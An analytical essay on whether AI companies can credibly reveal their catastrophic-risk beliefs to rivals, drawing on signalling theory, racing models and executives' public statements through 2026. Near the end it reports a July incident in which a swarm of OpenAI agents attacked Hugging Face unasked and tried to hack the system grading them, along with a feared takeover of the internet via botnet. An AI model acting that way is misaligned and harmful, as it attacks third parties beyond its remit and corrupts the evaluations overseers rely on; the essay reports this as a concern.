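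The more a company would gain commercially from a rival's slowdown, the more it has to give up to be believed. If the slowdown had no commercial value, any signal that cost more than $1 billion would be enough. If it were worth $20 billion, the signal would have to cost more than $21 billion. An honest company therefore has to give up more than its commercial gain, because otherwise that gain alone would explain what it did.

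A rival can also infer a company's risk estimate from how much it pays for a slowdown. If the company pays $4 billion, it must believe the risk is at least 2%, because at any lower figure the slowdown would be worth less than that to it. This inference depends on the rival correctly estimating the company's commercial gain from the slowdown. If that gain were $5 billion, the company would pay $4 billion even if it saw no danger. Competitors know only roughly how much each would gain commercially if the others slowed down, so even a fairly large sacrifice may prove very little.

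A company can prove its worry more cheaply with a signal that costs a worried company less than an unworried one, just as studying is easier for able applicants. Burning cash costs both the same, but delaying a dangerous product costs the worried company less because it expects to avoid a larger loss. Suppose a company can delay one of its own models, which carries a separate danger. The worried company puts that danger at 2% and the unworried company at 0.2%, with the same $100 billion at stake. The delay loses $3.3 billion in revenue, but the worried company avoids an expected loss of $2 billion, so its net cost is $1.3 billion. The unworried company avoids only $0.2 billion, so its net cost is $3.1 billion, slightly more than the $3 billion it would gain from being believed. The delay is therefore convincing, and it costs the honest company less than half of what it would have had to burn.

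Rosenstock warns that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. A start-up that gave up $3 billion might not survive to benefit from its rival's restraint, while a technology giant would barely notice the loss. The richest companies can most easily prove that they are afraid, so a poorer company's failure to prove it is weak evidence that it isn't afraid.

### Four ways to pay

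CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). (The report later became part of a dispute on OpenAI's board because Helen Toner, one of its authors, was a director.) *Decoding Intentions* defines costly signals a little differently from Spence, as statements or actions that bring the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through. It describes four mechanisms, which differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether it can recover it.

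| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | Yes, by keeping its word |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | No |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Partly, depending on what it does later |

Hassabis's answer in Davos is a mild case of tying hands. If every other developer agreed to pause and Google DeepMind carried on, critics would quote him for years. But he would face that criticism only if the others agreed, which he didn't expect soon, so an executive who saw little danger could have given the same answer.

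Hassabis went further in July, when Semafor reported his proposal for an American standards body. Companies would share new models with it 30 days before launch, and if major risks emerged, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown. An American body doesn't need the whole world's consent, so Hassabis is more likely to have to keep his word. Until a government sets up such a body, though, he gives up little by proposing it.

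The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 is closer to a sunk cost, because OpenAI could not recover the effort it had spent on finding the model's dangers. CSET discusses the card as an attempt to go beyond public statements. The card was evidence that the company had looked for problems and would admit to some of them. But OpenAI released the product at the same time, so the card was poor evidence of what the company would give up because of those problems. Writing it also cost very little compared with the sums in the example above.

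CSET's best-known case is an installment cost. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude but held it back until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET says Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid the kind of hasty competition that ChatGPT's release then seemed to set off. CSET adds that the company wanted to promote better norms in the industry and did not expect to win the money back through a larger market share.

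The delay was supposed to prove that motive, so a sceptical rival can't assume it. The rival saw only that Anthropic waited and then released Claude after others had gone first. A company would behave this way if it feared starting a race but saw no point in sitting out one that had already begun. A young company might also have waited because it lacked the staff or computing power to serve the public, or because it wanted someone else to test demand first.

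The size of the sacrifice is also unclear. The strength of a signal depends on the cost the company expected when it made the decision. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone knew how much money a chatbot could make, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up little.

CSET's example of a reducible cost is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand. Amodei told the Davos audience that Anthropic had pioneered this kind of research, which he compared to neuroscience, and was now trying to use it against bad behaviour it had found in its models. The research costs money up front but may pay for itself if it makes products more reliable. A company that spends heavily on it probably believes that understanding its models is worthwhile, but rivals can't easily tell how much of that belief comes from concern about catastrophe and how much from the hope of more sales.

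*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why such signals may fail when they matter most. The paper is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both problems also apply to companies.

They call one of them the power shift problem. A signal sent today has to remain convincing even if the sender later becomes far more powerful and has far more to gain by going back on it. In the earlier example, if AI became so valuable that a rival's slowdown was worth $200 billion commercially, a signal would have to cost more than $201 billion, which hardly any company could pay. Broken promises may also go unpunished. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country benefited. Shareholders might be just as forgiving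 of a chief executive who broke a promise to a competitor.

The other is the type shift problem. Signalling models usually assume that the sender's character stays fixed, but governments and companies change their leaders, and leaders change their minds. A chief executive who was sincerely frightened in January may be less frightened in December, when the company is close to winning. Patell and Guest therefore put more hope in measures that change what the sender will later want to do, or that remove the dangerous option, than in measures that only reveal its present intentions. They also note that reassurance may need to last only until the strategic situation changes. For an AI company, that might be the length of an agreed slowdown.

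### Evidence that a company could have withheld

A company that has evidence of danger may not need to sacrifice anything to be believed, because it can use verifiable disclosure, which means showing the evidence and letting others check it. A company can also withhold its evidence, so its rivals have to decide what to conclude when it shows nothing.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that listeners should assume the worst when a seller withholds information. Suppose a company has tested its model and scored the danger from 1 (slight) to 5 (severe), with every score equally likely beforehand. The company wants customers to think the model is safe, and it can hide the score but can't fake it.

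If every company stayed silent, customers would assume the average score, 3, so a company with a 1 or a 2 would do better to publish. Once those companies publish, silence means a 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so a company with a 3 publishes as well. The average for those still silent is now 4.5, so a company with a 4 publishes too. Only a company with a 5 has nothing to gain by publishing, so customers conclude that a silent company has a 5.

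Silence may mean something different to a rival. A company that wants its competitor to slow down wants to look alarmed, so it would publish a risk rating of 5 first and hide a 1. Its silence therefore suggests that it has found no serious danger. As with cheap talk, the meaning of silence depends on which way the company is biased.

The argument fails if the company might have had nothing to publish, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose only half of all companies have run the test, and customers can't tell which ones. Companies with scores of 1, 2 or 3 still publish, but those with a 4 or a 5 now keep quiet, like the companies that never ran it. Customers estimate a silent company's danger at about 3.4, so the companies with the most dangerous models seem only slightly worse than average.

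If customers know that 90% of companies have run the test, only companies that score a 5 hide the result, and silence raises customers' estimate to about 4.3. So just establishing that a test took place can help a great deal. If an outside assessor confirmed which tests a company had run, without revealing any results, the company's silence would be more informative.

AI companies seldom know everything that a rival has tested or how hard it looked for a problem. A company that expects a bad result may decide not to run the test, and it can then truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger. Companies also withhold information for innocent reasons, but a rival could not tell from Anthropic's redactions to METR's study whether they protected trade secrets or hid an embarrassing result.

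### When a costly act has another explanation

The main objection to costly signals is that companies do expensive things for many reasons. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology companies so that defenders could prepare before others had similar models. This is decent evidence that Anthropic feared what hackers might do with the model, but much weaker evidence of what it believed about a wider catastrophe. Giving chosen partners exclusive access can also be good business.

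Some costly acts aren't meant as signals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments or from companies in other industries and countries. A competitor that sees a delay might not be able to tell whether it came from restraint or from a chip shortage.

Defenders of the view that companies mean what they say can reply that few explanations fit several of a company's acts at once, even though any single act may have many. Suppose a rival thinks a company is equally likely to be worried or unworried about AI risk. The company then does something that 80% of worried companies would do, and that 40% of unworried ones would do for ordinary business reasons. The rival should now put the chance that the company is worried at 67%, up from 50%. After three such acts, each with a different and unrelated business explanation,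 that chance rises to 89%.

Extra acts add little evidence unless their business explanations are unrelated. If a shortage of computing power alone would explain a late release, a restricted release and a smaller training run, the three acts together are hardly better evidence than one, and the rival's confidence should stay near 67%. A company that wants to be believed would do better to choose sacrifices that no single business motive could explain, such as withholding a profitable model, publishing embarrassing results and letting outsiders examine its work.

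CSET uses the term "multivalent signalling" for sending more than one signal, and warns that the signals can contradict one another. If the company in the example also did something that an unworried company was twice as likely to do, the rival's estimate of the chance that the company was worried would fall from 89% to 80%. That could change the rival's decision if it faced the payoffs in Aumann's stag hunt, described earlier, where a hunter should cooperate only if she is at least 87.5% sure that the other will. If a worried company would keep its word and an unworried one would not, the rival would slow down after the three consistent acts but go back to racing after the contradictory one.

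## The view that incentives, not hidden beliefs, prevent restraint

Learning what a company believes about risk is useful only if its rivals would then act differently. Several economic models of AI development suggest that they often wouldn't. The developers in these models agree on how large the danger is and hide no beliefs about it, but they may still race because each gains from being fast and bears only part of the harm.

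### When knowing more about a rival raises the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much of its capability to give up for precautions. The team with the most capability left wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It can also grow when the teams learn more about how capable they and their rivals are.

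A case with two teams shows why. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Precautions that cost 1 unit make a system completely safe, those that cost 0.6 leave a 40% chance of disaster, and so on. Each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If both teams then choose as well as they can, the results are:

| What each team knows when it chooses | Chance of disaster |
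| --- | --- |
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that doesn't know who is ahead has an even chance of winning. Cutting its precautions from 1 to 0.9 would raise that chance only to about 55% and would bring a 10% risk of disaster if it won, so it takes full precautions. If the team instead knows that it is 0.3 ahead, it can take precautions of at most 0.3, because with any more its rival could overtake it by taking none. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that learn they are far apart can still be careful, but close races become so dangerous that knowing the gap raises the average risk.

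This is weak evidence against sharing risk judgments, because the teams learn how capable their rivals are and already agree about the danger. Each team also chooses only once, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that such models leave out what happens when developers can watch each other and respond.

### A danger that everyone shares

According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of a possible catastrophe may not deter AI developers, because it would hurt each of them whether or not they caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first company to launch a very powerful AI wins a prize worth 100 and pays 10 to launch. The launch is safe 90% of the time, and otherwise every company loses 1,000. A company that launches first can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10, which is −20. If its rival launches first, it can expect −100, so it launches even though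 it expects a loss. If every company lost 10,000 in a catastrophe instead, the two figures would be −920 and −1,000, and launching first would still be better by 80.

The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies launch despite an expected loss, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. But this result depends on the strong assumption that if a company waits, its rival will launch anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If waiting reduced that chance from 10% to 9%, a company that would lose 10,000 in a disaster would prefer to wait. The paper itself cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which developers who have not yet begun to race can cooperate stably if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

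Beliefs about a rival's competence can also make the race worse. If the company in the example thinks its rival's launch has only an 80% chance of going safely, it expects to lose 200 by waiting and 20 by launching. The paper calls this extra incentive to launch a "saviour premium". It is largest for companies that fear catastrophe most, so a rival that knew only how much such a company feared catastrophe might be wrong to expect restraint. Evidence that the rival was as careful as the company itself would remove the premium.

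### What one company can achieve by slowing down

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far these incentives could push developers from what would be best for them jointly. In the model, three labs each choose how much computing power to devote to making their AI more capable during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that reaches the end of this period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

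In Gan's example, three labs acting together would accept a month's delay if it lowered the accumulated hazard by 0.0025, just enough to make up for getting their profits a month later (a hazard of 0.01 is about a 1% chance of catastrophe). A lab acting alone would require a reduction of about 0.083. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own work adds, which raises the requirement to 0.0075, and the rest reflects its fear of losing the prize. The labs therefore race and finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, although all three know that the common speed that maximises their joint payoff would take 69 months and reduce that chance to 6%.

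One lab's restraint doesn't help much. If it alone slows to the common speed, its rivals cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is only 27% of what it would be if all three slowed. A lab might therefore make a large sacrifice and convince everyone that it was afraid, and most of the danger would remain.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, if the accord led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs would raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

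These numbers illustrate the argument but are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and sets the prize's reward for speed to produce that result, so the model isn't independent evidence that competition is this strong. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule would still cut it to about 4%, but fear of losing the prize would explain less of the difference. The labs also choose one speed for the whole period, so none of them can speed up to punish a rival or slow down to reward it.

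### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed whenever they like. Each develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as possible). Safety research raises the threshold of safe capability at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. When the more advanced firm goes beyond it, both face a hazard, a yearly risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means developing at speed 1, while pacing means developing at speed g along the threshold, so that capability never gets ahead of safety.

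A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, they grow at g(α − β). Let r be the rate at which the firms discount future profits, and let the hazard above the threshold be a constant, h. Starting level with each other on the threshold, each firm's future is worth, in years of current profit:

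Pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

Racing: 1 / [r + h − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by slowing down. Take r = 0.08, α − β = 0.05 and g = 0.5. The cut-off is then 2.5% a year, and pacing is worth 18.2 years of current profit. If the hazard is 1%, racing is worth 25 years, so both firms race. Exchanging views would not help, because neither firm has misunderstood the other. If the hazard is 5%, racing is worth 12.5 years, and both would be better off pacing.

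The firms may still end up racing, because racing remains an equilibrium (a pattern that no firm gains by abandoning on its own) until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.10, that threshold is 7.5%, so at a hazard of 5% either racing or restraint is possible. As in the model described earlier, a firm that slows alone loses ground and gains little safety. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up and then races again. It ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout.

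The two firms can avoid this by making their speed depend on what they see. Each paces as long as the other has always paced, and races forever after any departure. Both have to expect this response, but a firm that can see how fast its rival is going doesn't have to judge whether the rival's public warnings are sincere. Above 7.5%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain from even a short period of safety.

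Both firms in the paper know the hazard, so it doesn't cover private estimates that fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Its formulas can be extended to that case. Suppose one company believes the hazard is 1% and the other believes it is 5%. The first expects a payoff of 25 from racing, so learning its rival's estimate won't stop it unless it thinks the rival may be right. If it had to make one permanent choice, it would need to be about 55% sure of the rival's figure to prefer pacing. A company that trusts its own researchers more than its rival's is unlikely to become that confident without seeing the evidence.

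Now suppose both companies privately put the risk at 5%, but each thinks the other puts it at 1%. Both would race because each expects the other to, so in this case hidden beliefs do prevent restraint. If the companies learned each other's real estimates, neither would change its own, but both would see that pacing was possible.

### Progress that rivals can't see

A threat to respond is weaker if a company can get ahead before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a firm's internal progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys the result, after a fixed lag. Whatever the length of the lag, firms can't sustain pacing if the hazard is below the lower cut-off, and they can if it is at or above the upper one. Between the two, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough, because a firm that cheats can race in secret for the whole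 lag and keep the lead it builds.

The more closely the firms compete, the shorter the lag has to be. With the figures above and a hazard of 5%, the longest lag that allows pacing is about ten and a half years. If α is raised to 1 and β to 0.95, profits still grow at the same rate when both firms advance together, but each firm gains much more from being ahead, and the longest lag falls to about ten months. AI companies may well be closer to this second case, because their customers can switch to whichever model is best.

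Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal research. METR's November study of Anthropic contained information of this kind, though redactions limited what rivals could learn from it. Such an evaluator would need to report the company's progress, which it could do without forming a view on how dangerous the company's leaders think their work is.

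### Trusting a rival to stop

In the earlier of their two papers, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that AI is dangerous to develop but not to have, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each could see immediately when the other stopped, neither would develop beyond a certain point, because a firm that stopped there could count on its rival to follow.

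If one firm stops and its rival takes time to find out, the firm that stopped falls behind and remains in danger while the rival carries on. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is eventually certain. Both firms are rational and know the hazard, but neither is willing to stop first. Faster detection rules out this equilibrium. But each firm would still rather stop second, so they may go somewhat too far while each waits for the other.

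Stopping is harder when a firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other to be rational. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. When it is intermediate, two rational firms may both stop immediately, but they may also race forever. When it is high, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is likely to keep racing, which limits the chance that two rational firms never stop.

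Faster detection has two opposite effects on a firm's willingness to stop. A firm that stops first benefits because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a firm that is supposed to stop at the same time as its rival can now continue for a while with little downside, and stop only after checking that the rival has stopped. If both firms reason this way, their agreement fails.

The paper's own example assumes an extreme hazard, equal to 1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, a disaster arrives after a year of development on average. For a firm that thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the paper's formulas give these results:

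| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | What rational firms do |
| --- | --- |
| 3 years | They may stop together at once, or race forever |
| 1 year | They always race forever |
| 3 months | They may stop one after the other, with at most a 60% chance that neither ever stops |

With a three-year delay, waiting for confirmation is so dangerous that stopping together can work. With a one-year delay, waiting becomes attractive, but going first is still too risky for a firm. With a three-month delay, going first is no longer too risky.

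This is a poor argument against monitoring in general. In the example, a firm that saw a 50% chance that its rival was rational would be in the high-trust zone at all three delays. With a milder hazard of 0.6, improving detection can do the same damage when trust is about 40%, but only if the average delay is between roughly two and three years. But the example suggests that slightly better monitoring could disappoint people who expected it to produce restraint immediately.

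Fudenberg and Koh treat trust as confidence that a rival is rational. But a perfectly rational company that saw almost no danger would never stop, just like the irrational firm in their model. A worried competitor couldn't tell the two apart, so uncertainty about a rival's risk judgment could cause the same failures as uncertainty about its rationality.

### Why the models disagree about transparency

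Letting developers see how far their rivals have got can increase the danger in *Racing to the Precipice* and prevent it in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The results differ because each developer chooses only once in the first paper, so seeing a close rival gives it a reason to cut corners. In the second, developers can keep adjusting their speed. Each can respond when it sees a rival speed up, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from trying.

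Publishing the research itself has a different effect. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the speed that was best for them jointly. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research because that research would make every lab's AI more advanced. But labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

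Evidence of danger, the subject of the early-warning model described earlier, can also change a rival's estimate of the hazard. An evaluator who could confirm a company's speed would make pacing easier to enforce, but only evidence of danger could persuade an optimist that pacing was worthwhile.

### What the models take for granted

These models all assume that developers know how dangerous their work is, so they can't show that hidden beliefs don't matter. They do show that shared knowledge of the danger may not be enough to produce restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies' beliefs about the hazard determine whether they want to pace at all, so it matters a great deal if one company's estimate is above the lower cut-off and the other's is below it. Once both know that the hazard is high enough to make pacing worthwhile, seeing what the other does matters more than hearing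 it repeat its concerns.

The developers in these models also treat a disaster mainly as a commercial loss. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to the harm to everyone else. At a hazard of 1%, racing was worth 25 years of current profit and pacing 18.2. Extending their formula to include this weight shows that a chief executive who thought a disaster would be as bad as losing a further 62 years of current profit would prefer that both firms pace. Someone who expects a catastrophe to kill their family might easily think it that bad. If the leaders who issue warnings are sincere, restraint would probably be easier for them than models of pure profit-seeking suggest.

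Another assumption is that stopping, or staying within the safety threshold, ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a permanent risk remains after both firms stop. A higher risk at every level of technology would then lengthen the race, because firms that already expected a disaster would have less future profit to protect. Two companies could therefore agree on the size of the danger and still draw opposite conclusions, if one thought stopping would end it and the other thought it was too late.

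Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms. With immediate and perfect observation, their result in *Racing to Ruin* extends to larger groups, since each firm that stops can expect the others to follow in turn. Doubt makes this much less secure, because a company that is 90% sure that each of four rivals will follow, with independent doubts about each, can be only 66% sure that all four will. The incentive to race may also grow with the number of firms. In Gan's example, where each additional lab brings its own computing power, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

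## What companies have said about catastrophic risk, and to whom

What rivals can learn from a company's public warnings depends on what makes those warnings change. If leaders report their real risk judgments, they should sound more worried when new evidence of danger appears and otherwise say much the same thing to everyone. If they say whatever suits them, their statements should change with the audience and the company's commercial position. The record since 2023 allows only a rough test, because the evidence and companies' commercial interests have often changed at the same time.

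### The record up to early 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not.

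The statement gives no probability, date or remedy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% could sign it sincerely, since a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives. The two developers in the earlier example could both have signed it, although they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% and 3% and drew opposite conclusions about what to do.

Individual leaders have said more specific things:

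| Date | Speaker | Audience | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 | Altman | Investors, at an event | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| April 2023 | Sundar Pichai, Google | Television viewers | Humanity could at some point lose control of the technology |
| May 2023 | Altman | US Senate subcommittee | The industry could cause significant harm to the world |
| July 2023 | Amodei | US Senate subcommittee | In two to three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks |
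| November 2023 | Altman | An interviewer | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
| January 2024 | Altman | Business leaders in Davos | Human-level AI will change the world much less than people think |
| April 2024 | Zuckerberg | An interviewer | Nothing that developers will work on in the next year comes close to an existential risk |
| February 2025 | Musk | Podcast listeners | There is a 20% chance of "annihilation" |
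| September 2025 | Amodei | Axios event in Washington | There is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| January 2026 | Amodei | The public, in an essay | There is a "real danger" of damage to civilisation |

Musk and Zuckerberg have been the most predictable. Musk had been warning about extinction for about a decade. In 2016, an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". A rival who already knows their views learns little when they repeat them. Altman and Amodei have changed their tone more often, so their statements offer a better test.

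### The same leader before different audiences

Comparing a speaker's statements is fair only if they were made close together, before he had much time to change his mind. Altman made two such statements in May 2023. At the Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal reminded him of his 2015 remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs. He talked about significant harm to the world only after Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman still hadn't said what his worst fear was. Two weeks later Altman signed the statement on extinction.

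His beliefs probably hadn't changed much in two weeks. He was vaguer with people who could regulate him, as those who think companies understate risk would expect. But he also asked the same senators to create an agency to license powerful models, which someone trying to keep regulators calm would be unlikely to do.

*Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI's list of inconsistencies between what AI companies say and do, contrasts Altman's "lights out" with his later remark that AI would change the world less than people think. The two statements are compatible, because the first describes a bad case and the second describes what he expected to happen. Altman did choose the milder point for an audience of potential customers, but he was speaking a year later, when both his information and OpenAI's business had changed. A group compiling contradictions is also likely to pick the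 most damaging pair from hundreds of remarks.

Amodei gave senators a more specific warning than the one he had signed two months earlier, describing how the harm could happen and when. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay about how well AI could turn out, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that his next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warned of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly. He also told readers to avoid "doomerism", in which he included calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was telling people to take the danger seriously, but not seriously enough to ask for sacrifices. Eight months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

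### What the quoted probabilities refer to

The percentages that company leaders quote can't be reliably averaged or ranked, because they may refer to different outcomes. Musk's 20% was for annihilation. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could also include disasters that most people would survive. The risks he usually writes about include cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. If he thought that one in five of the outcomes he had in mind would kill everyone, his figure for annihilation would be 5%, a quarter of Musk's. If he thought that four in five would, his figure would be 20%, the same as Musk's. A listener can't tell from the 25% alone which is closer to his view.

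Different time spans also make these statements hard to compare. In June 2015 Altman said that "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", without saying when. Zuckerberg's reassurance in April 2024 covered only what developers would be working on over the next year. One person could believe both, because a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei has since written that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He thinks they can make it very small with the right choices. He objects to the way people sometimes imagine building AI, as rolling dice "with some fixed, random probability of disaster".

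If he is right, a single percentage leaves out the information a rival most needs. Suppose one leader thinks the chance of disaster is 35% if companies race and 5% if they slow down, and that they are twice as likely to race as to slow down. That leader will quote 25%. Another leader, who thinks the chance is 25% whatever anyone does, will quote the same figure. The first has a strong reason to want an agreement to slow down, while the second has none. Two leaders who quote very different figures might also agree on how much slowing down would help.

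### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei came closer to answering that question in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September 2026. He argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and said two developments had convinced him.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Amodei wrote that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more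 capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer takes in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic committed to do on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought that some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
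3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He did not propose to halt training. He thought calls to pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But he said that even an extra year or two now could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". This claim about how much slowing down would help is more useful to a rival than the 25% figure alone, though "greatly" is imprecise.

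### How the other leaders responded

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But their leaders did not all endorse the same thing.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The next day he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though details still had to be settled, and linked it to Google DeepMind's proposal for a standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

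Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much weaker proposal than Amodei's, because Amodei's main fear was AI speeding up its own development inside the companies, which can happen without any release.

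Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing in a post on 15 September that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to go only as fast as it safely could. He said users would reject agents that ignored their wishes, and courts would hold companies liable for harm. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes him as saying that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking anyone else to wait. He welcomed independent evaluators and urged other labs to follow Meta in using most of their computing power to serve users rather than for self-improving AI.

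Zuckerberg's argument is reasonable for harms that a company can survive and pay for. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it has, however many people it harms. His post also doesn't make clear whether he thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely or thinks each company will avoid one without an agreement, which a rival hoping to change his mind would need to know.

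None of these replies, as quoted in the press, included an estimate of how likely a catastrophe was. The leaders took positions on a policy, which people can support for different reasons. Their endorsements also weren't independent, because Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all read Amodei's essay and knew about the same incident. Each may also have found it awkward to be the one who objected. Their agreement within a day is therefore much weaker evidence than if the four labs had reached the same conclusion separately.

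### What Amodei added in November

In the sequel, Amodei called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". He also proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

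Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei had not explained why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. The question is useful because a yes would mean that only competition is stopping Amodei from pausing, while a no would mean that his estimate of the danger, or of the benefits he would be giving up, is also holding him back. Hassabis gave a tentative yes to a version of the question in Davos.

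### Statements for and against the speaker's interest

Critics, including the investor David Sacks, soon questioned Amodei's motives. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero wrote that one reading of the essay was that it was marketing for the sale. Romero, who takes Amodei's worries at face value, also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, those two companies had the most to gain from an agreement that kept every company in its current position.

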